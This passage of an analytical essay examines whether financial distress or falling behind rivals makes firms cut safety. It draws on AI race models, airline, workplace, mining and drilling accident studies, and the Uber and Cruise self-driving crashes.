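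How dangerous racing must be before firms do better by slowing down depends on how much profit they would give up. Suppose their profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and by 5 percent if both kept pace with safety research. If the risk is constant, keeping pace is better for them only when racing brings a chance of disaster above about 5 percent a year. Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh also find that slowing down together is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

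In both models, the trailing side shows less restraint. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower's speed adds no danger until it catches up, because only the most advanced AI can cause a disaster. A follower racing to match the leader therefore differs from Bhopal's managers, who removed protections from a plant that was already dangerous.

Developers can race even when none of them is trailing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three identical developers. Each gains customers by getting ahead, while all three share the risk of catastrophe. With the paper's illustrative numbers, they finish a critical period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common speed limit. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

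Gan attributes most of the speed to competition for customers, but this result is partly built into the method. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of competition at the level that would make them do so. The model shows that competition could have a large effect, but it does not measure the effect's actual size.

#### An experiment with people

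Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed how 338 people, playing in pairs, behaved in such a race. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

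The experiment didn't support its preregistered predictions. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, a bigger lead was estimated to make Unsafe slightly more likely. The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor than the lead, and players tended to answer Unsafe with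 Unsafe.

The rules also let a player who was behind and expected to lose choose Unsafe without risking a setback, since only a winner or a tied player could suffer one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same game, notes this asymmetry. A real trailing developer doesn't have that protection, because its model can cause harm and lead to lawsuits even if a rival's model is better.

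On average, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers did, probably because Unsafe moves had helped them get ahead. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore have missed any effect of falling behind.

### Telling the two explanations apart

A failing firm and a trailing developer may both cut back on safety, but probably at different times and in different ways. Cuts caused by a lack of money should depend on the firm's finances and what its owner has at stake, while cuts caused by competition should depend on how close the nearest rival is.

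| What happens | If money is the problem | If the race is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A rich developer falls slightly behind | Little change | It shortens safety testing |
| A trailing developer raises a lot of money but stays behind | Safety spending recovers | The pressure remains, and the money may go into catching up |
| A trailing developer catches up with the leader | Little change, or an improvement if revenue rises | Both come under more pressure |
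| The leader gets far ahead | The follower cuts if it loses customers and investors | The leader can afford to be careful, and the follower may give up |
| An owner decides to close a project | Long-term safety investment stops | The pressure to release disappears |

A developer that falls behind may also lose customers and investors, so both explanations would predict cuts to safety spending. The most useful cases for telling them apart are those where only one condition changes. For example, a large investment can end a developer's shortage of money while leaving it just as far behind the leader, and a rival's surprise release can put a developer behind even though it still has plenty of money.

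It would also help to know what the developer cut. Cuts to safety staff or computing power suggest that it is short of cash, while shorter testing suggests that it is in a hurry. Someone who looked only at the safety budget would not notice if a rich developer kept hiring safety researchers but gave them less time to test each model.

Rasmussen's theory is harder to separate from either explanation because drift can happen under any steady pressure. It predicts that many departments will gradually lose protections, often without anyone clearly deciding to remove them. If a developer drops a test the week after a rival's release, that looks more like a reaction to the race. Drift is a better explanation if the developer's tests have become a little shorter with every model for three years, but the pressure behind it could be financial or competitive.

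The leader's behaviour is also useful evidence. Theories about failing firms don't explain why a rich, growing leader would cut back on safety when a rival gets closer. If the leader shortens its testing then, and lengthens it again when the rival falls behind, a shortage of money can't be the explanation.

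## Accident statistics for firms short of money

To find out whether a lack of money makes firms less safe, researchers compare richer firms with poorer ones, or a firm's good years with its bad ones, and try to rule out other explanations. Nobody has given one of two identical firms extra cash at random and counted the accidents at both. Most of the research is about low profits, debt or a lack of assets, and much less is about firms that trail a rival.

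### Airlines with low profits

US airlines suit this kind of research because they must disclose their accounts and federal investigators log every accident. Golbe (1986) found little correlation between profits and accidents at the main domestic carriers before the industry was deregulated in 1978. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, pointed out that such studies covered too few airlines, years and accidents to detect a modest effect.

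Rose used a longer record, covering 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986. She measured financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. An accident can itself reduce profits, so she compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin. She also adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, and flying abroad or in Alaska.

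Airlines with profit margins 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average) had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. By comparison, Alaskan carriers had about three and a half times as many accidents as similar airlines elsewhere. The estimate for profits is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

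An alternative explanation is that good managers both make money and run safe airlines. Rose tested this by comparing each airline only with its own average, and the estimated effect became larger and more precise. Permanent differences in management can't explain why the same airline had more accidents after its worse years, though a new team that was worse at both making money and preventing accidents could.

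The effect was clearest at smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines. She suggests that they may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that regulators may watch them more closely. The gap between small and large airlines could be chance in the accident data, but it also appears in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, where it is too large to be chance.

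Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) found a different pattern in 915 accidents at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, airlines had the most accidents when their profits were very close to their target, and the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that profits were above or below it. The pattern also held for 5,829 lesser incidents. Madsen thinks people near a target take risks to reach it, often without realising. He called the effects "statistically meaningful, but still very small" in The Daily Universe's *BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk* (2012).

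The main weakness is that Madsen seems to have inferred each airline's target from its recent results, and its managers may have had a different figure in mind.

Madsen's pattern could explain why earlier researchers disagreed. If accidents peak near the target, a straight line through the data slopes up or down depending on whether most airlines in the sample are below or above the target. But he and Rose disagree most about firms with heavy losses, and the Bhopal plant was losing heavily. By rough figures for 1983, it spent $1.24 for every dollar it took in, a margin of minus 24 percent. Rose's formula predicts that an airline with that margin would have 26 percent more accidents than one breaking even, or between 63 and 95 percent more if the airline were small. Madsen's pattern implies fewer. Neither prediction is very reliable, because Rose's smaller airlines rarely had margins anywhere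 near that low.

Struggling airlines may also have more to fear from a crash. An article in BusinessDay on how airlines buy and sell aircraft for safety reasons reports that the financially weakest were the most willing to spend more, because a profitable airline can survive a scandal and a failing one might not. This needn't contradict Rose, since a struggling airline might spend more on new aircraft, which passengers and journalists can see, and less on giving mechanics enough time for inspections, which they can't.

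### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Far more people get hurt at work than in plane crashes, so injury records allow more precise estimates. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched 2002 to 2009 injury records from 25,380 US workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. They left out banks and regulated utilities.

When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or 22 percent of its assets, injuries per hour worked rose by 5.6 percent the following year. Injuries that kept the worker off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent. A workplace with the sample's average of 353 employees and its average injury rate has about 15 injuries a year, so a 5.6 percent rise is less than one extra injury a year.

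These estimates compare each workplace with itself at other times. Injuries rose after debt did, and future debt didn't predict injuries, so it's less likely that costly injuries drove companies to borrow. But the links between injuries and both cash flow and cash in the bank disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces only with themselves. They accept that this part of their work isn't strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

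They therefore looked for events that gave companies money, or took it away, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- A 2004 law let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Companies with profits abroad received a windfall.
- Credit markets froze from August 2007. Companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due found it hard to replace.
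- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, so oil producers had more to spend at their other workplaces, including those that had nothing to do with oil.

Cohn and Wardlaw paired each affected workplace with a similar one that the event hadn't touched. On average, injuries were 8.4 to 11.9 percent lower when cash flow was one standard deviation higher, and the effect was generally stronger in companies with more debt. The oil test is the weakest, because its 150 workplaces belonged to only 19 companies. Unmeasured differences between the paired workplaces could explain any one of the three results, but they are unlikely to explain all three, because the events affected largely different companies. This is probably the best evidence that a shortage of cash makes ordinary workplaces less safe.

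Other studies that Cohn and Wardlaw review mostly agree. In Chinese coal mining, Nie and Zhao (2015) found more deaths at companies with more debt. Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some sign that debt affected airline accidents, but only at carriers that owed more than they owned. The theory of firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause would predict this pattern. Filer and Golbe (2003) found the opposite, that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. However, they had a small sample and counted violations that inspectors recorded rather than injuries, so they would have missed cuts to training or maintenance that broke no rule.

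#### Pressure from lenders

Lenders can also demand that a firm cut costs. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below a certain multiple of earnings, and a borrower that breaks one gives the lender a say in how it runs the business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the resulting pressure to more injuries and illnesses among rank-and-file employees. A firm under this pressure may still have money. It resembles Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, whose parent wanted lower costs, more than it resembles a firm that can't pay its bills.

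#### Busy mines and poor mines

A drop in sales leaves a firm with less money for safety, but it also reduces the revenue the firm loses when it stops work for safety. Suppose an inspection stops a mine for an hour, and the mine produces ten fewer tons of ore. The mine loses $10,000 if ore sells for $1,000 a ton, and $20,000 if it sells for $2,000. Higher prices therefore give the owner more money for inspections but also a stronger reason to skip them.

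In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used swings in world metal prices to separate the effect of demand on safety from the effect of cash flow. When prices rose, American metal mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. But when a mine's cash flow rose without any extra reason to produce, injuries fell. A shortage of cash made these mines less safe, but booming demand had a larger effect.

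In 1984 the Bhopal plant would have lost almost nothing by stopping production, because it couldn't sell what it made. That should have made it a good year for repairs. The managers cut maintenance anyway, so the pressure on their budget must have outweighed the low cost of stopping. A frontier AI developer whose sales are growing quickly looks more like a mine in a boom. It has plenty of money for testing, but each week of delay costs it more than it did the year before.

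#### Chemical sites

The most relevant data on chemical plants come from a US rule under the Clean Air Act that requires sites handling dangerous chemicals to report their accidents. In *Drivers of Accident Preparedness and Safety* (2004), Kleindorfer and colleagues reviewed the reports for 1994 to 2000 and found that sites were more likely to have accidents if their parent companies had more debt relative to equity, and less likely if their parents had larger sales.

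These accidents resemble the Bhopal disaster much more than falls and strained backs do. But the evidence on debt is weaker than Cohn and Wardlaw's, because it shows only an association. Companies that borrow heavily might have bought older plants, for example. The financial figures are also the parent company's, so Union Carbide's large sales would have made Bhopal look like one of the safer sites.

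### What happened when Texas drillers had to buy cover

Debt and profit don't directly measure how much an owner stands to lose from an accident. In June 2001 Texas passed a law that changed that amount for its oil and gas producers. It required every operator to buy a bond or similar cover, so that someone would pay for environmental damage even if the operator went bankrupt. The requirement took effect as each operator renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers charged more to operators with poor safety records or too little money to pay for damage.

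In the years before the rule, 60 percent of these operators took in less than about $250,000 a year, in 2010 dollars. A small operator that polluted a water supply could simply go bankrupt.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower compared the number of blowouts and "orphan" wells before and after the law. In a blowout, oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well. An orphan well is one that its operator abandons without sealing. The changes below come from the paper's online appendix.

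| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down about 23% |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down about 69% |
| Blowouts, compared with the trend in Louisiana | Down 51% |
| Orphan wells left by departing firms, per lease | Down 65% |

These effects are far larger than those in the studies of profits and debt. Violations fell among small drillers but not among large ones, as one would expect if small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy. Boomhower also checked the other rules Texas changed around that time and found them mostly procedural.

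The blowout figures are less certain than they look. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so he used totals for the whole state. The comparison with Louisiana accounts for anything that affected both states, such as the price of oil, but its margin of error is wide. The true fall in blowouts could be anywhere from about 5 to 97 percent.

Part of the improvement came from firms going out of business. Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28 percent did so in the year the rule took effect, up from 17 percent the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed about the same, at 7 percent. The American Economic Association notes that the small drillers with the worst records quit, and Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This makes it hard to say how much safer any one small driller became.

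The Texas results support the theory that owners neglect safety when they can't be made to pay for accidents. They don't show that losing money makes a firm careless, because bankruptcy protected a small, profitable driller from accident costs as much as it protected one making losses.

The bonds also didn't solve the problem of old wells. Mother Jones (2025) reports that Texas still has more than 10,000 orphan wells, and more than 147,000 other inactive wells with a known owner.

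### Selling an asset near the end of its life

Accident statistics for plants about to close are scarce, partly because such plants don't stay open long enough to provide much data. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examines a fairly similar situation in old wells. It covers hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 and earns the owner nothing.

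Owners can avoid that bill by selling the well first. About 8 percent of wells changed hands in a typical year, and those earning the least were sold most often, usually to a buyer smaller than the seller. A digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. For wells that went from a large firm to a small one, the difference was about 9 percentage points.

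One innocent explanation for some of this is that small firms often have lower costs, so they can keep an old well producing after a large firm would have given up. Wells that went to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But this can't explain all of the gap in plugging, because the gap appears among wells that had already stopped producing. Sellers may also have chosen the wells that were most expensive to plug, which would make the sale itself look more harmful than it was.

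Although an unplugged well leaks slowly rather than exploding, the study suggests a risk in Union Carbide's plan to sell the Bhopal plant. If a buyer had come forward, it might well have been a smaller company with less money for repairs and less to lose in court.

### Nuclear plants sold into competitive markets

Competition can also make a plant safer, or at least no more dangerous. From the late 1990s, utilities transferred about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Price regulation had let the utilities pass some of their costs on to customers. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make a quick profit.

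*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after reactors changed hands. Hausman compared these reactors with ones that hadn't changed hands, before and after each transfer. The two groups had similar safety records beforehand. In an earlier version, published in her dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), she estimated that the transfers led to 17 percent fewer unplanned changes in power, 46 percent fewer fires and 35 percent fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Workers' total exposure to radiation fell by 25 percent. The estimates for the three kinds of event are imprecise, but she could rule out even moderate increases.

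Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of this work on unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found much smaller improvements. When they excluded 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It is therefore doubtful that the transfers made reactors much safer, but they also didn't find the decline in safety that the critics had predicted.

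Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor is very profitable, because fuel and other variable costs are low compared with the price of electricity. An accident that shuts the reactor for a week therefore loses a week of large profits. After the transfer, the owner bore the whole loss instead of passing part of it on to customers. Bhopal's owner had no such reason to keep its plant running.

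The reactor data test the effect of competition, and few of the reactors were in decline when they changed owners. In a summary of the paper, Hausman (2014) wrote that some ageing plants might struggle to stay profitable in the longer run, and her results can't show how their owners would respond. She also couldn't measure the risk of a meltdown directly.

### A profitable company that cut anyway

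In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed managers' decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. The board's final report in 2007 traced the pressure to BP's senior executives. They had set targets of cutting budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent for 2005, although much of the refinery was in poor repair.

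BP was making billions of dollars a year at the time, so it did not need to save money on valves. Texas City is therefore evidence that profitable firms also cut safety, and it supports the idea that cutting budgets makes a dangerous plant more dangerous.

Texas City also shows a problem with the statistics. A researcher who compared accidents with parent companies' profits would count it as a disaster at a healthy firm, which would weaken the apparent link between money and safety. The same would happen with Bhopal. At both plants, money was short because someone higher up had decided it should be, and the parent's accounts wouldn't show this. If that is common, studies that use company-wide figures underestimate how much tight budgets matter at individual sites.

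### Contestants who are behind

None of these studies measures how far a firm trails its rivals. The closest evidence comes from contests, where researchers can see each contestant's rank and how much risk they take.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 American mutual funds between 1976 and 1991. Investors tend to put more money into the funds that rank highest at the end of the year, and managers' pay usually grows with the amount they manage. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased the volatility of their investments over the following months more than funds that were ahead. However, when Busse (2001) repeated the analysis with daily instead of monthly returns, the effect disappeared.

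Weightlifting gives a cleaner test, because lifters have to announce the weight before they attempt it. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) could therefore separate the risk an athlete chose from the result. Athletes just behind the leaders took the biggest risks, while the leaders and those far behind were more cautious.

This resembles Madsen's finding that airlines have the most accidents when they are close to a target. Both findings suggest that a trailing developer would be most tempted to cut corners when catching up seems possible. That pattern also fits the race models, in which a close follower creates more risk than a distant one.

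A weightlifter who attempts too much usually fails the lift and hurts only his own ranking, whereas a company that shortens its safety tests puts other people at risk. The company might take more risk than a weightlifter because others bear much of the harm, or less because an accident could bring lawsuits and new laws. Evidence from weightlifting can show that people just behind a leader gamble more, but not whether companies in that position gamble with safety.

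### What the numbers miss

Firms close to failure are the hardest to study. Eleven of Rose's 35 airlines left the industry before her data ended, mostly through mergers. Cohn and Wardlaw could track changes within a workplace only if it appeared in the injury survey at least twice, and only 7,918 of their 25,380 workplaces did. Their most careful comparisons therefore left out any factory that closed soon after its first survey. If safety collapses in a plant's last year or two, as it did at Bhopal, these studies could easily miss it.

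Poor reporting may also hide some of the effect. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records 90 of them. If it lays off its safety staff and then records only 90 of 120 injuries, the official figure stays the same. In Rose's data on lesser incidents, international flights had only 1 to 5 percent of the number she would have expected. She thinks under-reporting probably explains at least part of the gap, but couldn't rule out that international flights really had fewer incidents. If struggling airlines also reported a smaller share of their incidents, the true effect of low profits on incidents would be larger than her estimate.

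Some measures are harder to fake. Hausman favoured unplanned changes in a reactor's power as a measure because meters record the electricity it sends to the grid. Blowouts are also hard to hide, which is one reason to take Boomhower's result seriously despite its wide margin of error.

#### Why nobody can count disasters

The biggest obstacle is that accidents are rare. As a rough rule for this kind of analysis, the smallest effect a researcher can reliably detect is about 2.8 divided by the square root of the number of accidents. Detecting an effect the size of Rose's, 7.4 percent, would take about 1,450 accidents. She had roughly 980, which explains why her main estimate was only borderline significant.

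About 120 of those accidents were fatal, or four a year. If fatal accidents depend on profits as weakly as accidents in general do, it would take about 360 years to record enough of them to detect the link. With 20 disasters on the scale of Bhopal, researchers could detect an effect only if each standard deviation of financial trouble nearly doubled the risk. There have been far fewer than 20 such chemical disasters, so no study can directly measure how commercial decline affects them.

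#### From minor injuries to catastrophes

Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller accidents and hope they have the same causes as big ones. In aviation this is fairly reasonable. Rose argues that fatal and non-fatal accidents probably come from the same process, and that whether anyone dies is often a matter of luck. Her estimate for fatal accidents alone is larger than her estimate for all accidents, but less precise.

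In a factory, ordinary injuries and chemical disasters have fewer causes in common. Most workplace injuries come from falls, overexertion or contact with objects. A non-slip floor prevents some of these but does not stop a runaway reaction. Both kinds of accident do depend on maintenance, training and supervision, and Cohn and Wardlaw describe all three as places where a company short of money can cut spending. Their results make it more plausible that a firm in financial trouble will also neglect a storage tank, but they are little help in estimating how much more dangerous the tank becomes.

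The risks of personal injury and of a major accident sometimes move in opposite directions, as they did when Bhopal's workers stopped using the leaking pumps. The Chemical Safety Board found that Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before the explosion, and that BP's managers had wrongly taken this as a sign that the refinery was safe. Using injury rates to judge safety also assumes that danger comes from work. There are fewer falls when fewer people are climbing ladders, but a full tank of MIC is just as dangerous when less work is being done.

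## Uber and Cruise: self-driving developers that trailed Waymo

An accident investigation can sometimes show why managers at an AI company removed a particular safeguard, which statistics about airlines and mines can't. The self-driving car developers Uber and Cruise had serious accidents while competing with Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, and outsiders investigated both in detail. Both developers relied on a parent company to pay for heavy spending on a product they hoped would be very valuable, and neither was a declining business.

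### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Herzberg was probably the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch discarded the record of where she had been, so the software couldn't predict that she would walk into the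 car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. After that it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible, so it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20, ignoring the time that brakes take to reach full force.

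The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Vasquez was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against inattention. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing causes.

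### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

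Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried one person to watch the road and another to record anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. Vasquez probably wouldn't have watched a show with a colleague sitting next to her, though the colleague might also have been looking down when Herzberg crossed.

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so drivers working alone needed closer supervision. Cameras in the cars recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phone use. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

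Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for safety as well as for running the tests.

Uber had also reduced the number of sensors when it switched from Fords to Volvos in 2016. Former employees and industry experts said this left the cars with more blind spots than the Fords or competitors' cars, according to The Star's *Uber’s use of fewer safety sensors prompts questions after Arizona crash* (2018). This doesn't explain Herzberg's death, because the sensors detected her in plenty of time.

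### How far behind Uber was

Uber's test drivers had to intervene much more often than Waymo's. Waymo's cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California, while Uber's were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles in Arizona (Wakabayashi, 2018, *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*). Cruise's cars averaged 1,250 miles in California, counting only interventions for safety (Lee, 2018). The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but that can't plausibly explain a more than 400-fold gap between Uber and Waymo.

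Morris (2018) writes in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber as a whole was making enormous losses, and that many observers thought its future depended on replacing its paid drivers. But the self-driving unit wasn't short of cash. Insiders told Business Insider in 2018 that it was spending between $600 million and $1 billion a year.

Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered closing Uber's self-driving unit, according to a New York Times report that Boing Boing (2018) quotes. He decided to keep it and planned to visit the Arizona team in April 2018. The team wanted to take him on a ride without human intervention. Uber also planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona that December.

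The Bhopal plant's owner had also thought about closing it, and once the order to close came, the plant's managers had little reason to invest in it. Uber's managers could still hope to save their unit by showing quick progress. Business Insider's sources said the managers feared for their jobs, some of which paid around $1 million a year. The threat of closure can therefore lead managers to neglect a plant or to rush a product.

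### Was Uber saving money or catching up?

#### The second operator

Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car was an "operational decision" that let it put more test cars on the road. It said a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for the driver to do. The NTSB agreed that the tablet made the task easier but pointed out that the driver now had to look away from the road to use it.

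Uber's switch from two drivers per car to one doubled the number of miles that two drivers could cover, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. If Uber had 100 drivers on a shift and each car covered 100 miles, they would cover 5,000 miles in pairs and 10,000 alone, for the same wages but with half as many people watching each mile. A company that mainly wanted to save money would have kept the mileage constant and employed fewer drivers. Uber wanted more miles because developers believed that driving more would improve their software faster. The change looks much more like an attempt to catch up than a response to a shortage of cash.

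The source of the pressure is less clear. Vasquez told investigators that the change coincided with Khosrowshahi's arrival and seemed "more a policy decision than an advancement in the technology", according to TechYes (2019). Uber replied that it had made the decision before he took over. If so, managers can't have been trying to impress him, but they could still have been trying to catch up with Waymo.

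Being behind didn't make Uber's cut inevitable. Cruise also trailed Waymo at the time, but Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise used two operators in each car.

#### The brakes

Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for switching off the factory braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. There is no good evidence of a hidden commercial reason. But Uber solved both problems, with Volvo's help, by December 2018, nine months after the crash. It could have done this before testing on public roads, though it would have fallen further behind.

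The evidence about Uber's own emergency braking is less clear. In November 2017, according to Business Insider, a product manager asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. Two days later, several engineers emailed colleagues to say they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Some employees believed that part of the reason was to impress Khosrowshahi with a smooth ride.

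The engineers cited safety as the reason in their email, since a car that brakes hard unnecessarily can cause a crash. Employees said the software sometimes mistook the shadows of branches for moving objects, though Uber denied this. If the employees were right, the engineers had grounds for concern. The two-day gap suggests that the planned demonstration influenced the engineers, but they might have made the same choice without it.

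The two decisions are harder to defend together. The engineers began relying entirely on the driver in emergencies within weeks of Uber removing the second person from the car. Poor communication may partly explain this. One engineer told Business Insider that teams often didn't know when another team had disabled a feature. Rasmussen described the same problem in plants with several layers of protection.

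Uber's senior managers had been warned. An email to top management about frequent accidents later leaked, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (Efrati) dates a manager's warning to five days before Herzberg's death. One of the lead safety drivers also wrote to the head of the unit that week. The drivers' biggest complaint was about working alone.

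#### After the crash

After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months while its competitors continued, which left it even further behind. It still came back with more precautions: two people in every car, Volvo's braking switched on, a camera system that detected drivers looking away, and a top speed of 25 mph on a one-mile loop. This is evidence that trailing is not enough on its own to make a developer cut safety.

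The managers were still in a hurry in September 2018, when they told senior staff that the unit had to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents that Business Insider saw. But federal investigators were examining the unit, Arizona had suspended its tests, and the unit needed Pennsylvania's permission to restart testing. Outside scrutiny seems to have outweighed the pressure to catch up, at least for a while.

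Arizona scrutinized self-driving tests very little before the crash. It didn't require developers to apply for permission to test, and Morris reports that officials left Uber alone even after San Francisco had stopped Uber's tests because its cars were running red lights.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, was much closer to Waymo than Uber had been. In 2023 both companies won approval to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. Days later, a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle, according to Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*.

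On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

Cruise tried to show officials a video of the accident the next day, but internet problems interrupted it in three meetings, and Cruise's staff didn't tell the officials that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated and found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident, according to Luu's notes on the investigation.

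The law firm concluded that nobody at Cruise had deliberately misled regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

These findings are mostly about how Cruise treated regulators, so they reveal little about whether competition with Waymo made its cars less safe. Cruise's leaders plainly cared about its reputation, but a company with no competitors would also want the public to know that another driver had caused the accident. The evidence that Cruise cut back on safety to catch up is therefore much weaker than the evidence about Uber.

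California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars before the end of October. EV InFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* says Quinn Emanuel's report attributed this to a "self-inflicted wound", because senior staff hadn't understood how a regulated business should deal with its regulators. Nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce, Carscoops reports.

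Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine for the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune. Even the full fine would have been small for a self-driving developer, since Uber's unit spent more than $1.5 million a day. Losing the permit did far more damage than a fine would have, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless taxis in San Francisco. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

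### Do careless companies lose?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find these cases encouraging. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber and write that "market success has been strongly correlated with safety." They describe Waymo as cautious and open, Cruise as more aggressive, and Uber's safety culture as notoriously lax. Waymo leads, while Cruise has closed and Uber has sold its self-driving unit. They think the relationship is causal, though they claim only that safety was "a factor" in Uber's failure. They leave Tesla's outcome open.

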